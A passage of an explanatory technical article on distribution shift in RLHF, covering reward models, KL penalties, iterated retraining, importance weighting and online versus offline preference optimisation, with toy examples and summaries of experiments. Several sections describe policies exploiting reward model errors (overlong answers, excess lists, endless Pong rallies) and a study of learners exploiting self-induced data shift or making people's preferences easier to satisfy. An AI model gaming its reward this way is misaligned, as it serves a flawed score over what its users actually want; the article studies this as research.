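# Distribution shift from training the reward model and the policy together in RLHF

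## The problem and the reasoning behind it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it is usually easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a rule that defines a good answer. A reward model learns to imitate the human judgements, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

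The reward model and the language model affect each other's data. As the language model changes, it writes answers different from the ones people first compared, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. If developers then collect new comparisons on the changed answers, the reward model's earlier mistakes will already have influenced those answers.

### RLHF in three steps

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. First, developers take a language model that has already learnt to predict text and train it further on example questions with good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. In the second step, the SFT model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. Developers fit the reward model to these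 pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a numerical score for the answer.

The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

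Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Training the reward model minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. This loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser and large when the loser scores far above the winner.

In the third step the language model goes through reinforcement learning. Researchers call it the policy, a term for the probability distribution over answers that the model gives for each prompt. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers, receives their scores, and shifts probability towards the kinds of answer that score well. The objective has two parts:

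maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, here the SFT model. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is measured in nats. At 1 nat, a typical answer is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how strongly.

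According to Lambert, training InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third. Recipes have since grown, and by 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of training that combine RLHF with other methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

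The reward model's score only approximates what people want, so training a policy to raise it can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, levels off or falls. Detecting this with human judges is expensive, so many experiments replace them with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores count as true quality. A smaller reward model learns from the gold model's labels, the policy trains against the smaller model, and the experimenters can measure the gap between the two models' scores at any point in training.

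### What the survey of open problems lists

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list distribution shift first among the difficulties of training a reward model and a policy together. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learnt from and the data it later works on. They describe it as a dilemma. A reward model that learns from offline data, meaning comparisons gathered in advance, is likely to misgeneralise, giving wrong scores to new kinds of answers. If developers instead gather feedback on the policy's own answers during training, the system becomes prone to auto-induced distributional shift, in which its own outputs change the data it learns from. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear.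 Errors can then accumulate, and feedback can no longer easily correct them "once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives".

The second difficulty is timing. Developers of language models mostly run the steps of RLHF one after another, so the reward model is inaccurate in precisely the region the policy moves towards. Developers usually respond by having people label answers from the current policy and retraining the reward model with the new labels. Repeated rounds of labelling, reward model training and policy training make up iterated RLHF. Developers have to decide how much to train the policy between reward model updates. Too little training wastes information in each batch of labels, while too much moves the policy into regions where the scores are unreliable. Casper and colleagues add that overoptimisation is hard to notice without labelled test data from those regions. They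 suggest watching the KL divergence, or the disagreement among several reward models, as a warning sign.

The survey rates both items "tractable", meaning that better methodology within RLHF could reasonably address them. Overcoming a "fundamental" problem would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, though the survey calls the line between the two categories soft. Its case for rating the distribution shift tractable is a single sentence saying that synchronous learning or other strategies can mitigate it. Synchronous learning means collecting feedback and training both models at the same time, which the survey itself describes as prone to auto-induced shift. The remedy for the first side of the dilemma thus leads to the second, auto-induced shift, and the rating holds only if that is the milder problem.

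The same survey also classes reward model misgeneralisation, even from correctly labelled data, as a fundamental problem, because no finite sample can perfectly represent an unlimited range of possible answers. It calls this a borderline case, since better sampling can and should reduce the problem. The "tractable" and "fundamental" ratings are compatible if the first means that developers can keep the shift small and the second means that some error will always remain.

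### A reward model that stays fixed

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if people label answers from the SFT model only once, even a large set of answers does not in general solve the problem.

Their argument starts from the fact that a reward model of a given design can express only some scoring rules. With unlimited pairs from the SFT model, training finds the rule with the lowest average loss on the SFT model's answers. Reinforcement learning, however, needs accurate scores for the current policy's answers, and the best available rule for those is the one with the lowest average loss on them. The rule learned from the SFT answers can at most match that rule, and it generally does worse once the policy has changed. More pairs from the SFT model do not help, because the gap does not come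 from sampling noise. The error carries over into the policy updates, so even unlimited labels and training may fail to reach the best policy.

An invented example with one feature, length, shows how large the effect can be. Let the true quality of an answer of L words be −((L − 200)/100)². Quality peaks at 200 words and falls away on both sides. The SFT model writes answers of about 100 words, and the reward model can express only straight lines: so many points per extra word. Near 100 words longer answers really are better, and the best line has a slope of 0.02 per word. Now let reinforcement learning lengthen the answers:

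| Length of answers | Change in score since 100 words | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | +2 | +1 |
| 300 words | +4 | 0 |
| 400 words | +6 | −3 |

The first hundred extra words improve the answers, but by less than the score rises. After that, the answers get steadily worse as they lengthen, while the score keeps rising at the same rate. A KL penalty would stop the policy sooner but would not correct the reward model's slope. Refreshing the reward model at 400 words does change the slope. The best-fitting line there has a slope of −0.04 per word, which moves the policy back towards 200 words. The new line would be wrong at 100 words, where it would still favour shorter answers, so the policy must not move far before the next refresh either.

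The argument depends on the model being a straight line, which cannot express the true rule. Ackermann and colleagues similarly assume that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgement exactly. They describe their result as a case of "covariate shift under model misspecification", meaning that the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels does not, and the model cannot express that rule. If the reward model can express it, the conclusion changes, because the true rule then has the lowest possible loss on both the SFT model's answers and the current policy's. Since a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny, unlimited labels on SFT answers would eventually determine the rule everywhere.

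Much of the difficulty returns because real label budgets are finite. Suppose the reward model in the example can express curves as well as lines. People would prefer a 100-word answer to a 90-word one 55.2% of the time, and a 110-word answer to a 100-word one 54.7% of the time. A straight line would put both figures at 55.0%. Telling the curve from the line would take tens of thousands of labels for each of the two comparisons. A few dozen labels comparing 300-word answers with 400-word ones would be enough, because people would prefer the shorter answer 95% of the time. So even when the reward model is flexible enough to be right, labels are most useful on answers like those the policy now writes.

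Deciding which of the two cases describes practice is partly a matter of judgement. Ackermann and colleagues treat the first as the general one. Disagreement among labellers supports this view. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known projects, and a single score cannot represent people with lasting differences in taste. But larger reward models can express more rules, so the shortage of labels probably limits them more than their design does. In both cases, the remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers or, failing that, to give extra weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce.

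*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that the reward model's average error on the current policy's answers is at most its root-mean-square error on its own training data, multiplied by a factor that depends on distribution shift. This factor equals 1 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. Collecting labels on answers closer to the current policy's distribution reduces the factor, but the bound describes a worst case and doesn't determine how many labels to buy.

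### When the policy supplies the data

Each time the reward model is refreshed, people judge answers written by the current policy. A second invented example follows an error through this loop. Suppose that, for every prompt, 20% of the SFT model's answers use bulleted lists, and that people like lists as much as paragraphs. The reward model overrates every list by 1.0, and β is 0.5. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The odds of a list therefore rise by a factor of e^(1.0/0.5) = e², or about 7.4. Suppose also that each round starts from the previous round's policy, measures the KL penalty from that policy, and uses the same uncorrected reward model.

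Only pairs with one list and one non-list can reveal the error. The table shows how many of 1,000 random pairs are of this kind. It also compares how many of them the reward model predicts the list will win (73%) with how many the list would win if labellers had no preference (50%).

| Rounds completed | Share of lists | Mixed pairs in 1,000 | List wins predicted | List wins expected from labellers |
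|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 320 | 234 | 160 |
| 1 | 65% | 456 | 333 | 228 |
| 2 | 93% | 127 | 93 | 64 |
| 3 | 99% | 19 | 14 | 10 |

After one round, the reward model's predictions differ from the labels by about 105 wins, roughly ten times what chance would produce, and any sensible retraining would remove the error. After three rounds, they differ by about 4 wins, only twice what chance would produce. Refreshing the reward model can therefore correct it early on, but later the labels provide little signal for doing so.

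The early rows also count against the more alarming reading of the survey. As a feature becomes more common in the feedback data, people judge it more often, and after one round the policy supplies more useful pairs than the SFT model did. The shift does harm only when it goes far enough to remove the alternatives. Underrated features are at greater risk. If the reward model marked lists *down* by 1.0, the number of mixed pairs would fall from 320 to 63, then 9, then 1, and after two rounds there would be little chance left to discover that people had nothing against lists.

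This result depends mostly on two assumptions. If every round measured the KL penalty from the SFT model instead of from the last policy, the share of lists would stop at 65% no matter how many rounds followed, and mixed pairs would stay plentiful. If developers kept the old comparisons when they retrained the reward model, it could still learn from the first 320 mixed pairs.

Casper and colleagues cite three papers for the claim that real systems behave like this, but none of them tests it directly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift". It defines this as a shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes, and stresses that it need not be bad. For example, a collision warning that makes drivers brake changes its own data in the way its designers want. The paper's experiments concern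 a learner's incentive to exploit such shifts. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers and can make the first less variable in future by predicting the second badly. Learners did not do this under ordinary training, but adding an outer loop that copied the best-performing learners could lead them to do it. A simulated content recommender showed a similar pattern. The experiments include no reward model or human labelling. The paper's only remark on human feedback is that a system could do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy, which is a different concern from a reward model's errors accumulating in its training data.

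*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different worry, that a learning system may change the preferences of the people it learns from. In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove simulated users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did so to a lesser degree. In the RLHF loop, the judges' preferences may stay the same while the answers they judge change. The paper supports the general idea that a learning system can shape the data it learns from, but it adds little on whether retrained reward models get better or worse.

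The nearest evidence comes from an RLHF project at OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They repeatedly collected comparisons on outputs of their current best policy, retrained the reward model and ran reinforcement learning again. They report a different kind of auto-induced shift, in the inputs, because each new model had to summarise summaries written by an earlier model. They did not measure its severity systematically, but found that more training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. One late model was worse than its predecessor. Shift is a possible cause, but they had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

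A brief appendix entry by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to the list example. When they considered starting reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy and measuring the KL penalty from it, the policy seemed to lose variety in unhelpful ways, and at some point it strongly favoured summaries that opened with "[X] reflects". They therefore always used the most recent supervised model for both, and they also trained on all past comparisons. This supports, though only anecdotally, the claim that diversity can decline over rounds. They also report that a simple change of procedure kept the problem under control, but they don't measure whether the lost variety had made any reward model error harder to correct.

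### Two senses of "online"

Much of the later evidence compares "online" with "offline" training, but the words have two meanings. Online training can mean that the policy learns from answers it has just written, whether or not anyone has updated the reward model that scores them. This is more clearly called online sampling. Online training can also mean updating the reward model with new judgements on the current policy's answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing both, by training the reward model and the agent concurrently with the user in the loop.

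Standard RLHF uses fresh samples but not fresh labels. The policy generates new answers at every step, but the reward model may have been trained on labels that are months old. This was the situation in the length example, where fresh samples did not correct the slope. Iterated RLHF uses both, with new labels arriving in batches. Offline preference optimisation uses neither, because it trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. Standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, has no separate reward model and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If RLHF with a fixed reward model beats DPO in an experiment, that is therefore evidence that fresh samples help, but it doesn't show how much updating the reward model with new labels would have added.

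## Experiments that freeze, retrain or reweight the reward model

### Early tests and the gold reward model

Researchers have collected labels throughout training since the first modern work on RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons of short clips of the agents' behaviour. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout it, the agents generally did worse, sometimes in strange ways. In Pong, some learnt to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

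In 2018, Leike and colleagues presented an experiment in which a new Atari agent was trained from scratch on a frozen reward model that was fully trained and already working. The reward model's predicted score kept rising while the actual game score fell. The reward model's labels covered situations that earlier agents had reached, but the new agent could reach others.

Language tasks have no game score to reveal such a gap, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the score from a gold reward model instead. They trained the policy with a proxy, a reward model deliberately too small to copy the gold model perfectly, much as no reward model fully captures human judgement. They found that larger proxies and more labels reduced overoptimisation, while the size of the policy hardly changed the shape of the overoptimisation curve. They kept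 the proxy fixed during training, so they measured the problem but did not test the usual remedy of retraining the proxy.

### Retraining with new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended the method to four rounds. Their policy has 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generates pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labels them, and a new proxy is trained from the same starting point as the last one. The policy is then trained for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The KL penalty has a coefficient of only 0.0001, so policies can move hundreds of nats from the SFT model.

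The main comparison concerns which labels the proxy learns from. In all three arms below, the policy restarts from the SFT model every round.

| Labels used in round four | Amount, relative to round one | Result in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | The same | Gold score stays positive at high KL |
| Sample from every round | The same | Slightly better than newest only |
| All rounds pooled | Four times as many | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

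In round one, by contrast, the policy's gold score collapsed past about 200 nats and turned negative. The arm with only the newest labels is the most informative about distribution shift because it uses no more labels than round one did, but a different policy wrote the answers. The fresh labels therefore prevented the collapse. This arm had only four random seeds (repeats with different random numbers), compared with eight for the others, but the difference from round one is large.

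The further advantage of pooling is harder to interpret because the pooled proxy is trained on both more labels and a wider range of answers. No arm uses the same total number of labels on SFT answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show how far a larger initial batch could substitute for refreshing.

Wolf and colleagues also tracked the proxy's errors within each round. They rescaled the proxy's and the gold model's scores to the same mean and variance, then measured the distance between the two distributions. In all four rounds, the distance grew again once the policy had moved beyond answers like those in the latest labels, and it grew fastest in the first round. A refresh thus moves the region where the reward model is accurate, but the policy can still leave that region. Later rounds brought smaller improvements, which levelled off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained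 after the fourth under every design they tried.

They also tested ways of carrying information forward that take less compute. Averaging the scores of all past proxies, or averaging the proxies' parameters, did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. By round four, with the larger proxies, averaging scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the labels.

The choice of starting policy mattered more. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, even though the proxy kept receiving new labels. With the same label-sampling scheme, the policy improved every round when it restarted from the SFT model. Starting from a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

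Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the survey's warning that errors become hard to correct once a policy stops producing alternatives. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. But the result does not show that the reward model had become impossible to correct, because a policy with little variety explores badly even when the scores it receives are accurate. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. In either case, restarting from the SFT model avoids the failure but discards whatever the previous policy had learnt.

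In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider whether the loop must eventually settle. They borrow the idea of a "performatively stable" reward model, which stays the same when it is retrained on human labels of answers from a policy trained against it. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model, but it requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because slightly different scores can favour a very different policy. Even a stable reward model could still be wrong about a feature that it had underrated and so driven out of the data.

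### Reweighting the old labels

New labels cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a refresh from the original ones. Their method, importance weighting, gives more influence to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write, by multiplying each pair's loss by a likelihood ratio. For a pair of answers A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

w = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π_SFT(A) × π_SFT(B)]

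where π is an answer's probability under the current policy and π_SFT its probability under the SFT model. If both answers have become twice as probable, the pair counts four times. With unlimited data, a reward model that minimises the weighted loss is the best one available for the current policy.

They first tried this on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model too simple to express the true reward. Standard training stalled, while three stages with the exact weights came close to the best possible policy. They then tested language models with 278,496 pairs labelled by a gold model. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model with new weights and continued from the current policy.

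On summaries of Reddit posts, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with plain PPO reached a 62.9% win rate against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model. With three stages of the new method, the win rate was 73.6%, with both figures averaged over three seeds. Single runs with larger Pythia models also improved, from 47.3% to 75.4% at 2.8 billion parameters and from 64.9% to 79.8% at 6.9 billion. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three points.

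It is doubtful that the weights produced most of this gain. The method also moves the reference for the KL penalty at each stage, from the SFT model to the latest policy, which lets the policy travel further. Some single-seed runs on the summarisation task separate the parts:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimiser and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
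| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The other 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds, and they may not come from the weights. Even when a reward model is retrained on the same pairs, its quirks may change somewhat, so the policy would gain less reward by exploiting the old ones. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would test this, but the ablation does not include such a run.

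The weights were also extremely weak. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes to each token multiply. If every token in two 106-token answers becomes 1.6 times as probable, the pair's ratio is about e^100, and that pair would outweigh the rest of the data. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised each ratio to the power 0.001, which turns e^100 into e^0.1, or about 1.11. They also replaced the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90% SFT model and 10% current policy. This caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent is applied, so in the main experiments no pair could gain more than about 0.2% in weight (10^0.001 is about 1.002), though a very improbable pair could lose about 10%.

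Stronger weights did not help. As the exponent rose from 0.001 to 0.03, win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend, always above PPO's 64.4% in the same set of runs. At 0.03, a ratio of e^100 becomes about 20, which is still a substantial correction. If the gain came mainly from correcting for the shift, it would probably depend more on the strength of the correction. The theory behind importance weighting is sound, and the method works on the toy problem, but the language results mostly support training in stages with a moving reference.

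In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a policy that continued from its predecessor kept improving, whereas in those by Wolf and colleagues it failed to recover. The KL penalty may explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 in their Pythia 1B runs, 500 times that of Wolf and colleagues, although the two setups may score answers on different scales. A stronger penalty may have limited overoptimisation, leaving the policy less to recover from. Answers still lost some variety. In a test with another model, 20 answers to the same prompt fell into an average of 11.3 groups with distinct meanings, compared with 11.9 under PPO.

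In the same experiments, training the policy for longer between reward model updates gave better final results than updating frequently. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because they reset PPO's value network, which predicts the score an answer will receive, at every update. Frequent updates therefore leave the policy learning from poor predictions much of the time. If so, this is a drawback of switching reward models, separate from the concern raised in the survey about wasting the information in each batch of labels.

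### Updating throughout training

Several projects in 2026 updated the reward model continuously or almost continuously. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematical reasoning. Its reward model scores each unfinished solution by how likely it is to end in a correct answer. A program checks the final answers, so new labels are reliable and easy to get.

Even so, simple updating failed. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. This happened because the new data was unbalanced. Almost all of the policy's solutions are correct on easy problems and wrong on hard ones, so the labels give the reward model little contrast between good and bad solutions to the same problem.

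Gao and colleagues made two corrections. One adjusts the reward model's threshold for each problem according to how often the policy solves it. The other gives rare outcomes more weight. If seven of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1/8 and the wrong one 7/8, so the two groups count equally. Each correction alone stabilised training and beat the frozen reward model. Using both worked best, and raised a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 15.4% to 16.7%.

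Fresh and correct labels are therefore not enough if the policy's success has made them lopsided. Ordinary RLHF is partly protected from this failure because every preference pair contains a winner and a loser. A related failure can still occur if the two answers become so similar that the label carries little information.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updated a reward model at every training step without new labels. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and trains only a small added module and the final scoring layer. For each prompt, it uses the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the winner and loser. On the Reddit summarisation task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, the win rate rose from 26.0% to 31.2% for a 3-billion-parameter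 Qwen model and from 30.2% to 38.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Labels that the reward model produces itself cannot easily correct its mistakes. If it overrates lists, it will tend to label the list as the winner. Updating only the scoring layer on these labels, without the policy's activations, lowered the summarisation win rate to 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for the frozen reward model, although it helped slightly on the chatbot task. The activations seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise cut the Llama model's win rate to 26.4%. The self-labelled pairs matter less. Without the loss that uses them, the win rate was still 35.7%, because another part of the objective still widened the gaps between scores.

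Huang and colleagues also report that the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in the Qwen runs and to 78.6% in the Llama runs. They measured this on the test set of UltraFeedback, a fixed collection of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, rather than on the trained policy's latest answers. The method improves results, but these figures do not show that it does so by keeping up with the policy's shift.

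Storing human judgements in a reusable form reduces the new labelling needed to get outside information. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to critique two answers before choosing between them. A second reward model scores the critiques, and they update it as the critiques change. Its training targets come from comparing each new critique with one that a person wrote earlier about the same answers. A single human critique can supply labels for many new outputs, whereas a preference label covers only its original pair. They report performance comparable to training with human critiques for every example.

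*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes RLER, a robotics method that alternates between updating the reward model on the robot's newest attempts and training the policy. On real manipulation tasks, it raised the success rate by 20% to 26% over the initial policy, and by 8% to 12% over training with a fixed reward model. Both methods had the same data and policy-training budgets, and RLER's advantage was clearest in conditions unlike those seen in training. This agrees with the newest-labels arm of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in a setting where success is a physical outcome rather than a score from another model.

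### A frozen judge that stayed accurate

A reward model does not always deteriorate when the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems using a frozen judge of about 26 billion parameters, which gives the probability that an answer is correct. Before training, they calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, adjusting its probabilities to match how often answers were right.

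Over 100 training steps the policy wrote 25,600 answers. The judge's average calibration error on them was 0.074, so its stated probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by about seven percentage points on average. The judge's mean score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of the widening gap that marks overoptimisation. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key.

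The conditions were favourable, however. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy, training was short, and a correct answer to a mathematics problem remains correct no matter how the policy phrases it. The judge's calibration data also came from four other models, so it had never depended on one model's answers. The policy did change, and its answers were about a quarter longer by the end, but the policy trained on the answer key also came to write longer answers, which suggests that the extra length was useful. The result comes from a single seed, and the company was testing its own model.

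The judge did become overconfident when the problems changed. In a separate run on problems that the initial policy mostly failed, it gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout, so the policy was not getting better at producing wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge had been calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not carry over to a set where most answers were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, far fewer labels than a full round of RLHF needs.

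### What simulated labels leave out

Most of these experiments replace people with a gold model or an answer checker, which makes repeated measurement affordable but also removes some of the ways in which retraining the reward model could go wrong. A gold model applies the same standard in every round. Human labellers disagree, get tired and may be replaced between rounds, so a retrained reward model may have to learn from judgements that no single score can fit. In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the answer with the higher gold score always won, so the labels had no noise even when the scores were close.

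A gold model is also a trained network that can make errors, and its scores may be unreliable when the policy is several hundred nats from the SFT model. Part of the measured rise or fall in "true" quality may therefore be the gold model's error. To check that their results did not depend on one gold model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both labeller and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the first gold model explains their results, but a single model still supplied the labels and graded the outcome.

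That arrangement hides the errors that matter most for auto-induced shift. Suppose people tend to prefer confident answers even when the answers are wrong. Each refresh would train the reward model to give confident answers higher scores, the policy would produce more of them, and labellers would prefer them again in the next round. If a gold model had the same bias, the experiment would record every step as an improvement, because the gold score defines quality. Refreshing can bring the reward model closer to its labellers' judgments, but detecting a fault in those judgments takes a separate measure of quality, such as expert checks that are not used in training.

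## Experiments that compare online and offline preference training

Distribution shift also affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to go out of date. The policy learns from pairs of answers written by other models or by an earlier version of itself, and its own answers become less like these as it trains. Several groups have measured how much this hurts performance by training one policy on old answers and another on answers it has just written.

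### How DPO does without a reward model

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. It begins with the policy that maximises RLHF's KL-penalised objective, the same rule that set the share of lists in the earlier example:

π(y) = π_SFT(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer, r(y) its reward and Z the rescaling factor for the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

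r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_SFT(y)] + β log Z

Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more probable. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels, and the loss for fitting a reward model becomes a loss for fitting the policy itself. Let h measure how far training has moved the policy towards the winner and away from the loser:

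h = log [π(winner) / π_SFT(winner)] − log [π(loser) / π_SFT(loser)]

DPO loss = −log σ(βh)

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is closely related to DPO. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed value of h. With β = 0.1 that value is 5, where the odds of the winner against the loser are about 148 times what they were under the SFT model.

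Neither formula depends on where the two answers came from, so the same loss also works for online training, where the current policy generates both answers and a reward model is used to choose the preferred one.

The source matters because both losses depend only on the ratio between the two answers in a pair. Suppose the SFT model gives answers A and B a probability of 49.5% each, and gives 1% to answer C, which appears in no pair. People prefer A to B. Two very different policies fit this label equally well:

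| | A | B | C | KL from SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 94.3% | 4.7% | 1% | 0.5 nats |
| Policy 2 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 3.2 nats |

Both policies make A 20 times as probable as B, so they have the same loss, even though Policy 2 mostly produces C, which nobody has judged. In online training, the reward model would have to score C, correctly or not, because Policy 2 would produce it often.

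### The same labels, used online and offline

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training, and later work has tried to explain their results. They took four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons, and relabelled them with an 11-billion-parameter gold model. In the offline arm, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. In the online arm, they first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label new pairs that the policy generated during training. A preference model serves the same purpose as a reward model but takes both answers as input together. Both arms therefore used the same gold labels.

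Online training takes more computation, so the experiment compared the two arms at equal KL divergence from the SFT model rather than at equal computation. Quality was the win rate against a strong fixed policy, as judged by the gold model. In both arms the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, the usual sign of overoptimisation. At a given divergence the online arm generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline arm was tuned by searching over learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online arm used a single configuration that earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

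To test whether online training did better only because it saw a wider range of answers, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run produced. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy saw the same answers and labels at different times. It did little better than ordinary offline training, except in the chatbot comparisons, where it came close to online performance. Performance suffered when they shuffled the pairs more heavily, but not when they shuffled them lightly. With this loss, a pair seems to be most useful while the policy is still likely to write similar answers.

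Training on better answers did not close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues used the finished online policy to write both answers in every pair and the gold model to label them. An offline policy trained on this data improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the answers it was trained on were far better than the ones it wrote. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, probably because those answers were close to what the policy wrote at the start of training.

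The offline policy was better than the online policies at telling winning answers from losing ones, but it wrote worse answers. Its implicit reward ranked the winner higher in 60% to 70% of the original pairs, compared with less than 50% for the online policies. Among offline policies, this accuracy had little relation to win rate. Offline training also lowered the probability of the winning answers in the dataset, though it lowered the probability of the losing answers more. Probability therefore moved to answers outside the labelled pairs, as it does under Policy 2 in the example.

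The last two tests weaken the case against coverage as the explanation. One replaced IPO with imitation of the winning answer. Online training mostly stayed ahead of ordinary offline training, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. The other test used policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly without closing, and on two of three tasks the shuffled data recovered more of it as the policy grew. The importance of order may therefore be due partly to small policies and to losses that lower the probability of the losing answer.

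The online arm's preference model stayed fixed throughout training. Its accuracy on the policy's newest pairs fell as the policy moved away from the answers that the gold model had labelled. This is the shift that the survey describes, and the online arm outperformed the offline arm despite it. The online arm used fresh samples but no fresh labels. The closest thing to an arm with fresh labels was the policy used as the fixed opponent, which had trained online against the gold model itself.

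### Two explanations for the gap

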